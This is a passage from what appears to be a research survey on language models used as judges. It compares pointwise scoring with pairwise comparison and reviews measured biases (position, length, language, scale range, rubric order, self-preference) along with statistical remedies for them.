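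LLMBar's pairs were filtered in a way that disadvantages comparison, and GPT-4o did only 2 points better with scoring. The text studies therefore provide evidence of some extra weighting in small or older judges, but little evidence about current ones. Three studies from 2026 add evidence from other material, and two of them use recent judges.

### Errors and harmless edits in images

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges react to real errors and ignore edits that don't affect quality. The four judges, Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, can assess images as well as text. The researchers took 600 tasks that ask for a written answer about an image and 750 that ask for a new picture. They generated a good output for each task, then had a model introduce a specific error, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or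 a shadow that falls towards the light.

Human annotators checked the edited outputs, more than 4,000 in all. They separately labelled edits that had done no harm, such as paraphrases, because a judge should treat the original and the edited version as equally good.

The table gives the percentage of edits the judges reacted to, averaged over all four judges with the simplest prompt. Any change in the score counts as a reaction in scoring, and a preference for the original counts as one in comparison.

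| Task and format | Reacted to a real error | Reacted to a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers, scoring | 60 | 54 |
| Written answers, comparison | 84 | 85 |
| Pictures, scoring | 48 | 38 |
| Pictures, comparison | 67 | 72 |

Scoring was steadier than comparison when an edit didn't matter, but it missed 40% of the errors in written answers and 52% of those in pictures, while comparison missed far fewer. Khan and colleagues conclude that comparison is the most reliable format, which is reasonable for someone who already knows that one version contains an error.

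The right-hand column gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. In comparisons, the judges preferred the original about as often when the edit was harmless as when it introduced a mistake. Scores changed somewhat more often for real errors than for harmless edits. If scoring were only a less sensitive version of comparison, it should not be better at telling the two apart, so this counts against the hiding hypothesis.

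This doesn't carry much weight, because editing a picture can leave visible traces, which would be a fair reason to prefer the original even if the edit doesn't contradict the prompt. The two formats also count reactions differently, since a rise in score counts as a change but a preference for the edited version doesn't.

Another result from the same study suggests that a single overall score is steady partly because it is coarse. When the judge scored several aspects of a written answer separately, which gave it more ways to register a difference, it missed 28% of the errors instead of 40%. But the share of harmless edits that left the scores unchanged also fell, from 46% to 33%. Part of the change is automatic, since several scores have more chances to move than one.

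The judges also had to explain their verdicts, and Khan and colleagues had a second model check whether the Gemini judge's explanations mentioned an error. When scoring, the Gemini judge often described a mistake without lowering the score for it, and this was less common in comparisons. A judge that noticed small losses of quality but rounded them away would do this. However, counting every error mentioned in its explanations as detected raised the detection rate only slightly, so the judge had probably overlooked most of the errors that its scores missed.

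A reference answer helped more. When the prompt included the original output as an example of a good one, the judges gave perfect scores to 15–22% of the flawed written answers and 22–30% of the flawed pictures. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because a flawed output can lose a point for some other reason. But they fit Hsee's experiments, in which a reference point made separate ratings more informative.

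### Louder and wordier speech

Distractors are easier to isolate in speech than in text. A computer can raise a recording's volume without changing anything else, but a language model that rewrites an answer may accidentally improve it. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used this advantage in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* to test six judges of speech quality, two of them general-purpose Gemini models and four trained for the task.

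The researchers synthesised 80 sentences and made each clip 6 decibels louder. They ran the comparisons in both orders and counted ties as half a win. All five judges that can compare clips favoured the louder version, with an average preference of 58%. Human listeners favoured it too, at 61%, although greater volume doesn't make synthetic speech any better. Four of the judges can both compare and score:

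| Judge and scale | Preference for the louder clip | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| SQ-LLM, 1 to 5 | 59.1% | 0.00 |
| UniSRM, 1 to 5 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 1 to 10 | 56.6% | −0.13 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, 1 to 10 | 61.6% | −0.19 |

SQ-LLM's results fit the hypothesis that pointwise scoring hides a bias. It preferred louder clips when it compared them but gave both versions identical scores. UniSRM's results also fit, because it preferred louder clips in both formats, and its small increase in pointwise score was statistically significant.

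The Gemini results are harder to explain by rounding. Rounding can hide a small effect in a single pair, but usually not in an average. In the model, if the perceived values are spread evenly between whole points, adding 0.4 to each raises 40% of the scores by one point, so the average rises by 0.4. The Gemini models' average scores for louder clips did not rise, which suggests that volume affected their judgments mainly when they compared two clips. The evidence is weak, because neither decrease is statistically significant and noise could have hidden a small increase.

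The sixth judge, SpeechJudge-BTRM, produces a continuous score, so rounding can't hide small differences. It didn't score louder clips higher, although it did give lower scores to clips that the researchers had made quieter. It can't compare two clips side by side, so there is no way to tell whether it would have favoured the louder ones in that format.

Huo and colleagues also tested 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one wordier. One concise version reads "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and its partner has about twice as many words. In comparisons, the judges preferred the wordier speech 71% of the time. Listeners chose it 55% of the time, which is too close to even to show a preference.

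Length alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers padded the concise clip with silence to match the length of the wordier one, the judges preferred the padded version to the original only 41% of the time. When the researchers repeated the clip's words instead, the figure was 46%. The judges seem to have liked the richer content, even though they were asked to assess how the speech sounded.

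Scores showed no consistent preference for the wordier versions. A judge's scores for two clips also correlated only weakly with its verdict when it compared them directly (0.14 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.10 for SQ-LLM). If scores were a coarser measure of the same judgment, they should agree more closely with the verdicts, though noise and frequent ties would weaken the correlation.

Emotional delivery affected both formats. Actors had recorded the same sentences in different moods, and four of the five judges that give scores responded to the mood. Some of that may be legitimate, because people penalised sadness even more than the judges did. Listeners chose the sad version over the neutral one only 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the judges. The judges' preference for the cheerful version is more clearly a mistake. They chose it over the neutral one 53% of the time, compared with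 41% for listeners.

One result fits neither hypothesis, because both assume that a distractor affects comparisons at least as much as scores. Adding half a second of silence to each end of a clip raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores by an average of 0.59 points, but its comparisons showed almost no preference for either version (51%). The assumption is evidently wrong for some judges and some distractors. UniSRM showed the opposite pattern. Adding a full second to each end left 86% of its scores unchanged, but it chose the padded clip in only 7% of comparisons.

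### Scores that are too high for everyone

Comparison can also look better than scoring because the scores cluster on a few values, even if comparison is no more sensitive to small differences. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models review research papers by comparing them. Comparison picked out papers with more citations than direct scoring did, but most of the direct scores were 6 or 7.

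*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* examined where that advantage comes from. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the comparisons into Elo ratings. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores were 0.422 and 0.410.

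The methods looked very different when the researchers used the results to accept or reject papers. The direct scores were 2.13 points too high on average, and 97% of them lay between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10, which pushes many papers below 6 regardless of the judge's assessment of their quality.

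They then chose a separate pass mark for each method so that each rejected 59.5% of papers, the share implied by the human scores. On the full set of 11,513 submissions, agreement between the direct scores and the human decisions rose from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.112. The Elo ratings reached only 0.079, although they needed about four times as many calls to the model. Comparison had placed the papers better relative to the original pass mark, but it had not ranked them better.

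In the rounding model, this adds the same amount to every answer's perceived value. A shift of two points changes no comparison, but it changes how many answers pass a fixed mark. The language of an answer can have a similar effect. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shift substantially from one language to another, but the judges remain about as good at ranking the preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one. On chat questions, a Qwen judge did so for 93.0% of pairs in English, 91.0% in Russian and 93.6% in Italian. Scoring is therefore vulnerable to irrelevant features that all the candidates share, which comparison cancels out.

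Alali and colleagues also found that a model matched experts' ranking better than their actual scores. When Qwen2.5-72B scored the coherence of replies to hate speech, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' scores. The weighted kappa, which also depends on how close the scores themselves are, was only 0.19.

The paper-review study also tested whether comparison does better because it uses more computation. On the 232 papers, averaging five direct scores per paper raised the rank correlation from 0.396 for a single run to 0.482. Elo ratings based on the same number of calls reached 0.410. With matched rejection rates, kappa was 0.296 for the averaged scores and 0.225 for Elo. So repeated scores can contain information that a single rounded score loses. Averaging helped much less in Landesberg's experiment, probably because ranking hundreds of papers of very different quality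 is easier than picking the best of four similar answers.

Changing the pass mark doesn't help with picking the best papers, either. The direct scores were good enough to divide the 232 papers into two groups, but 87 papers tied for the highest score, so there was no way to select a top 20 from the scores.

These results don't justify letting GPT-4o-mini decide which papers to accept. Rejecting every submission would have been more accurate than any of the methods on the full set, and a single human reviewer agreed with the other reviewers much more closely, with a kappa of 0.341. The best method also depended on the model. A tournament of comparisons ranked papers best with Llama-3.3-70B, while scoring five papers in one prompt worked best with GPT-oss-120B. No one restyled the papers, so the results don't show how much tone affects judgments in either format.

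### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would need controls that no study so far has combined. It could start with pairs in which one answer follows all the formatting rules and the other breaks one. A language model would rewrite every answer twice, once in an assertive style and once in plain prose as the neutral-rewrite control. A program would then check the rewritten answers against the rules again, in case the rewriting had introduced or fixed a violation.

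The same judge would evaluate these versions in both formats. For scoring, the researchers would record expected scores, which leave small differences visible. For comparison, they would record the log-odds that the judge gives to each answer, averaged over the two orders. Each format then yields two measurements, one for the effect of assertive wording and one for the effect of following one more rule. Dividing them gives

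$$r = \frac{\text{effect of the distractor}}{\text{effect of quality}}$$

The ratio has no units, so it can be compared between formats even though scoring uses points and comparison uses log-odds. It also separates sensitivity from distraction, which a reversal rate can't do. Suppose assertive wording adds 0.2 points to the expected score and following one more rule adds 1.0, so $r$ is 0.2 for scoring. If the same changes add 0.5 and 2.5 to the log-odds in comparisons, $r$ is again 0.2, and comparison magnifies both effects equally, as the hiding hypothesis predicts. If assertive wording adds 1.5 to the log-odds instead, $r$ is 0.6, and tone has three times as much influence relative to quality as in scoring.

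A judge that reasons in writing before it scores leaves little spread in its probabilities, so the researchers would have to average repeated scores. They would also have to repeat comparisons of unchanged answers for any judge whose output varies between runs. With the 13.6% repeat disagreement Yagubyan measured, two single runs could give different verdicts on up to about 24% of pairs, even without any restyling.

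The scale should also vary. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses a method that could be followed here. It has 17 judges score on several numerical scales, converts the results to a range of 0 to 100, and measures how often scores on each scale disagree with those on a five-point scale.

The answer would matter to anyone trying to improve scoring by making it finer. If $r$ is the same in both formats, expected scores will recover lost differences in quality but also restore the influence of tone. If $r$ is higher in comparisons, expected scores can recover those differences without giving tone the extra weight it gets when two answers appear side by side.

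## Which biases belong to each format, and can they be corrected?

Researchers can often cancel a bias that comes from a choice they made in the prompt by varying that choice and averaging the judge's results. Such choices include the order of two answers, the numbers on a scale and the order of the levels in a rubric. Biases that come from an answer's length, its language or the model that wrote it are harder to correct, because researchers have to rewrite the answer or estimate what the judge would have decided without the bias.

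### Position bias in comparisons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that the order of the answers could greatly change early judges' verdicts. They compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when it came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. It also asked them to score each answer from 1 to 10, not to choose between them, so showing a judge two answers in one prompt is enough to cause position bias.

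Position bias varies widely among current judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins strayed from 50%. The deviation was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it, so some of these judges may behave differently in normal use. Repeating the same comparison wouldn't have exposed Qwen 3 8B's bias, because it was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

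A judge's verdicts can depend on order for many pairs even when its overall lean toward one position is small. In one of the prompt layouts that Zarei and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first summary in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second in both orders on 12.3%. These nearly cancel, so its bias would be only half a percentage point by Norman and colleagues' measure, even though 23.7% of its verdicts depended on the order. Among the judges, this share was as high as 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) when they had to name the better summary overall, and 82% (GPT-4o-mini) when they had to pick a winner on each criterion separately.

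The direction of the bias can also change with the prompt. Zarei and colleagues put the news article before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the first position on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but mostly favoured the second when the article came last.

Position bias also depends on the material, so a judge that passes a position test on short chat answers may fail it on other material. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on another set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a deviation of only 4.1 points for the same model. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent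 verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order was swapped.

### What the order swap leaves

Judging each pair in both orders evens out advantages such as the 8.6 points Anand measured for the first answer, but it doubles the number of calls and doesn't settle which answer wins when the two verdicts contradict each other. If contradictory verdicts count as ties, DeepSeek-V3.1 picks no winner for 53% of the summary pairs.

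How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a ranking loses little, because contradictions mostly occur between items of similar quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, let $\Delta$ be the difference in strength between two items and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts then differ by

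$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

If two items differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly evidence of anything. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is a serious error.

They tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty. Gemma-3-4B, a very small judge, chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs. Its final ranking still correlated at 0.676 with the teachers', about the same as the 0.691 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on the most widely separated pairs predicted ranking accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking accuracy, which is not statistically significant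 with 12 data points.

This is less reassuring for best-of-n selection, where the candidates are often close. Brocai and Becker concede the same about leaderboards of similar models.

Averaging may also explain some of the improvement credited to swapping the order of the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 explain itself before scoring and averaged three runs in each order, which raised its agreement with human verdicts from 52.7% to 62.5%. Averaging six runs without the swap reached 60.9%, a difference of about one question out of 80.

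Offering the judge a tie can make its verdicts depend more on position, although it seems like an obvious way to prevent this. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a simple question about overall preference, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order rose in six of eight settings. Outright reversals usually became less common, but judges often named a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on one pair out of 1,200, and its share of order-dependent verdicts still rose from 53% to 70%.

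The tie option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each criterion, but much of the improvement came from judges declaring ties instead of picking a winner. With both the tie option and the analysis, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the verdicts and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. With the analysis but no tie option, they named the same winner in both orders on 37% to 73%. Nobody collected human labels for these summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries in the extra ties were equally good or the judges missed real differences.

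### Length, and the regression that subtracts it

In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the first-draft comparisons that had a winner. To control length, the researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length, counted the words automatically, and had the summarising model revise each draft until it was close to the target. The typical gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

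A leaderboard can't ask every model to rewrite its answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for AlpacaEval, which compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the method is a logistic regression with three parts. In simplified notation,

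$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\left(a + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{s} + d_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the difference in ability, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient $\varphi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes each additional word count for less as the gap grows. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero in the fitted regression gives the win rate without the effect of length.

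Suppose a model has $a = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0.6$, its answers are longer than the baseline's by $s$, and difficulty has no effect. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.76)$, or 66%. Removing the length term lowers it to $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). The official AlpacaEval leaderboard still ranks models by the corrected win rate (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026). Arena-Hard-v2 has a similar feature, which adjusts for length while fitting the Bradley-Terry model (*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, 2026).

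But the adjustment changes only the totals, not the individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a system that has to choose among several answers to one prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows the same problem in reward models, where a global correction can remove the link between length and reward over a whole dataset and still leave one among the candidates for a single prompt. The regression also doesn't distinguish padding from completeness. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the correction removes some of that advantage too.

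It is unclear how much of a problem length still is. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These values are surprisingly small, since sampling error alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with the number of pairs tested. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions padded with filler. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually picked the longer one. A fixed penalty for length would therefore improve some judges' verdicts and worsen others'.

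Longer answers can also score higher, but this is not always a bias. In the pointwise data of *Play Favorites* (2025), the association between length and score effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores of the same answers. The judges apparently gave longer answers higher scores because those answers were better, as the human raters also thought.

### Answers in different languages

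Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether judges favour English. They took multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, and had the judge choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. The preference for English is

$$\text{accuracy when the right answer is in English} - \text{accuracy when it is in the other language}$$

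If a judge were right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, the preference would be 20 percentage points. A judge that was always right would have a preference of zero.

Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, whereas M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the other language. The researchers averaged the results over both answer orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, so position could have affected that judge's results.

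One explanation is that judges favour familiar text. Perplexity measures familiarity, and is low when a model can easily predict the text. For M-Prometheus-14B, however, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the model also favoured an English answer more strongly when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Correcting for perplexity would therefore leave much of the bias.

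Translating both answers into one language would avoid the mixed comparison, but it might change their quality. It also wouldn't make the judge equally reliable in every language. Even when both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba.

### The numbers on the scale

Pointwise scoring avoids position bias between answers, but the scale can introduce other biases. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, shows that how well small judges rank texts depends on whether the scale runs from 1 to 5 or from 2 to 6. Both scales have five points, so an ideal judge would rank texts equally well with either. The table gives the rank correlation between the small judges' scores and human ratings of the coherence of news summaries, before and after Fujinuma's proposed correction.

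| Scale | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, corrected | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |

Part of the cause is a liking for particular numbers. On the 2-to-6 scale, Llama models of two sizes mostly answered 4, while the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2. Since models from one family share these habits, Fujinuma uses a small model to correct a larger one. The method, contrastive decoding, chooses the score with the highest value of

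$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}$$

Suppose the main model gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 3, while the small assistant model gives 0.7 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value is −0.51 for a 4 and −0.11 for a 3, so the judge's answer changes from 4 to 3. The method treats the assistant's high probability for a 4 as evidence that the main model's probability for a 4 partly reflects a general tendency to give that score.

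The correction raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation from 0.392 to 0.438. But nearly all of the gain came from the unusual scales, and the ordinary 1-to-5 scale with no correction gave 0.468. Llama-3.1-8B did best on the 3-to-7 scale, also without correction. Anyone with some human ratings could try a few scales and keep the best one, which is simpler than running a second model and doesn't require access to probabilities. When Qwen's 3-billion-parameter assistant was replaced with a 7-billion-parameter one, the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell to 0.282, because the larger assistant penalised correct scores. The tests covered nothing larger than 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether current frontier judges need the correction.

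### A rubric as a multiple-choice list

A detailed rubric describes each score level, and the judge picks the description that fits best. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question, so position bias can occur even though the judge sees only one answer.

In one test of position bias, each judge saw the same five score levels in ten orders: five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1. Every level appears twice in each position, so a judge that goes only by the descriptions should choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of the two close to 20% of the time. When a prompt asked for scores on several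 criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the results.

When a judge scored several candidate answers to each prompt, changing the order of the score levels changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be ties breaking differently, because whole-number scores from a single fixed order often give several candidates the same score.

Averaging over the ten orders balances the positions by design, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings. Compared with ten runs in one fixed order, it reliably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gain was about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the more biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

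Part of the gain probably comes from averaging different scores rather than from removing the bias. The judges ran at temperature 0 by default, where ten runs with an identical prompt give nearly the same score.

### Bunched scores and strict judges

Changing the order or range of the scale helps little if the judge gives almost everything the same score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate 300 sets of story ideas from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. Expected scores can recover some of the differences these ratings hide, but only if the judge's probabilities reflect those differences.

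The judges also differed in strictness. Claude Opus 4.7 gave sets put together by other models an average rating of 3.5, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.0. If each rated half of the candidates, the choice of judge could easily affect a candidate's score more than its quality does. Having one judge rate everything keeps the ranking fair, though a fixed pass mark may still be too easy or too hard. With several judges, one can subtract each judge's average if they all rate the same items, but this doesn't correct for differences in how widely judges spread their scores.

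When a ranking is built from many verdicts, the position bias of pairwise comparison is easier to remove than the biases of pointwise scoring. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, balances the positions, and the remaining contradictions fall mostly on close pairs, where they affect the ranking least. Pointwise scoring may need three to five rubric orders, some human ratings to choose the scale, and access to the model's output probabilities to separate bunched scores. For a single choice between two similar answers, correcting the bias often produces a tie in either format.

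### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference affects both formats, and it is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when that answer is in fact the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tried to separate bias from deserved preference. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then judged the answers with authorship hidden. Each judge received all eight answers to a question at once, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them.

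The researchers used three measures. Score bias is the score an answer gets from its own model minus the average score from the other seven judges. Rank bias is how many places higher its own model ranks it than the others do on average. The own-answer win rate is the share of rival answers that a judge places below its own. These are the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Score bias | Rank bias | Own-answer win rate |
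|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.64 | +0.73 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra looks modest when judged by its scores but heavily biased toward itself when judged by its rankings. A strict judge would produce this pattern if it gave every answer a low score but scored its own higher than the rest. Qwen 3.5 122B's answers were so weak that they ranked near the bottom even when it judged them generously, which is the only reason its win rate makes it look unbiased.

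Rank bias is the best of the three measures because it compares verdicts on the same answer and is unaffected by how strict a judge is, but it has a ceiling, since no answer can rank higher than first. Claude Opus 5's win rate of 99.4% means it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.04. The other judges must have ranked them at about 2.01, so its rank bias could not have been much above 0.97, however much it favoured itself.

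All eight judges had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places. The average was about the same when the judges ranked the answers without the five criteria, and slightly smaller when they could see which model had written each answer. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the criteria or on being told which model wrote each answer.

A model may rank its own answers higher than other judges do without favouring itself. If it thinks a certain drug is the right treatment, it will recommend the drug as a doctor and approve of the recommendation as a judge. If it is right about the drug and the other judges are wrong, its higher ranking is correct. The researchers had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts, so the study can't show whose rankings were better.

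Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having each of ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ideas from a shared list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher ratings on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

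To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression that accounts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are, and estimated how much higher judges score their own selections. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points. Without the two judges that bunched their scores, it was 0.003, which is effectively zero.

Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they again found no significant average effect but substantial variation, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down. *Play Favorites* found a similar split in ordinary text, using human scores as the standard of quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

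The two 2026 studies are compatible if self-preference works mainly through style or shared beliefs about facts. A model's medical answer contains both, which are missing when the model only selects from story ideas written by someone else. The selections did carry some trace of their origin, since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, but the judges may not have been able to use it.

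However, Chae and colleagues found that a selection scored 0.43 points higher when they described it as "your own selection" than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, showing model names slightly reduced the bias. A judge may not recognise its own version name, which could explain the difference. Hiding authorship is still a sensible precaution, especially when a model reviews and revises its own work.

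The simplest remedy is to keep a model from judging its own answers, but it may also be necessary to exclude related models as judges. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Given the 1.22-place preference for a model's own answers, this implies a preference of roughly 1.2 places for a sibling model's answers, which is nearly as large.

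*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the ratings instead. The researchers train a small neural network to adjust how much each comparison changes a judge's Elo ratings, aiming to bring all the judges closer to their consensus. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that this method can reinforce any bias that most of the judges share and can make an unusually good judge worse.

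### Sizes and remedies

The sizes below come from different tests and use different units, so they don't show which bias is largest.

| Bias | Format | Measured size | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Comparison | 24–53% of forced choices on overall preference depended on order for Zarei and colleagues | Run both orders | Twice the calls, and ties on contradictory pairs |
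| Length | Mainly comparison | Longer summary won 74% of decided pairs | Equalise length, or subtract it by regression | 57% after equalising; regression leaves single verdicts unchanged |
| Language | Comparison of answers in different languages | Most judges of Zhou and colleagues favoured English when the question was in English | Translate both answers into one language (untested) | Lower accuracy in some languages, and translation errors |
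| Score range | Scoring | Correlation with people from 0.313 to 0.468 for one judge of Fujinuma | Choose the scale using human ratings, or contrastive decoding | Need for ratings, or for probabilities and a second model |
| Rubric order | Scoring | Top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts for Xu and colleagues | Average over three to five random orders | More calls, and little gain for judges with weak bias |
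| Bunched scores | Scoring | Two judges of Chae and colleagues put at least 81% of ratings on two scores | Expected scores | Differences the judge didn't detect |
| Strictness | Scoring | Average ratings from 3.5 to 6.0 out of 7 | One judge for all items, or subtract each judge's average | Unequal spread, and unreliable pass marks |
| Self-preference | Both | 1.22 places out of eight for Ansari and colleagues; about zero on average in story selections | Hide authorship, and use judges from other families | Biases that the remaining judges share |

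## When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge can score answer A above answer B and then choose B when it compares the two. Often one of the verdicts is a mistake, but they can also conflict when the judge's ratings on each criterion stay the same, because it may combine those ratings differently in each format. Suppose it gives A 5 points for accuracy, 3 for detail and 3 for tone, and gives B 2, 4 and 4. If it scores each answer by adding up the points, A wins by 11 to 10. If it compares the answers on each criterion and picks the one that wins more of them, B wins by two to one.

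Contradictions can also come from rounded scores, random noise, and biases that affect one format more than the other. These causes have different remedies, so the kind of contradictions a judge produces matters as well as the number.

### Ties and opposite winners

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), preferences inferred from ratings differed from direct comparisons on 58.0% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 59.4% for people. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, which responded to about 5,200 instructions five times each. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, in both orders, with contradictory verdicts counted as ties. People rated and compared a sample of 500 pairs. The table breaks down the results as percentages of pairs.

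| | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 14.3 | 27.3 |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7 | 13.3 |
| Tie in the ratings only | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| Tie in the comparison only | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| Opposite winners | 8.9 | 14.2 |

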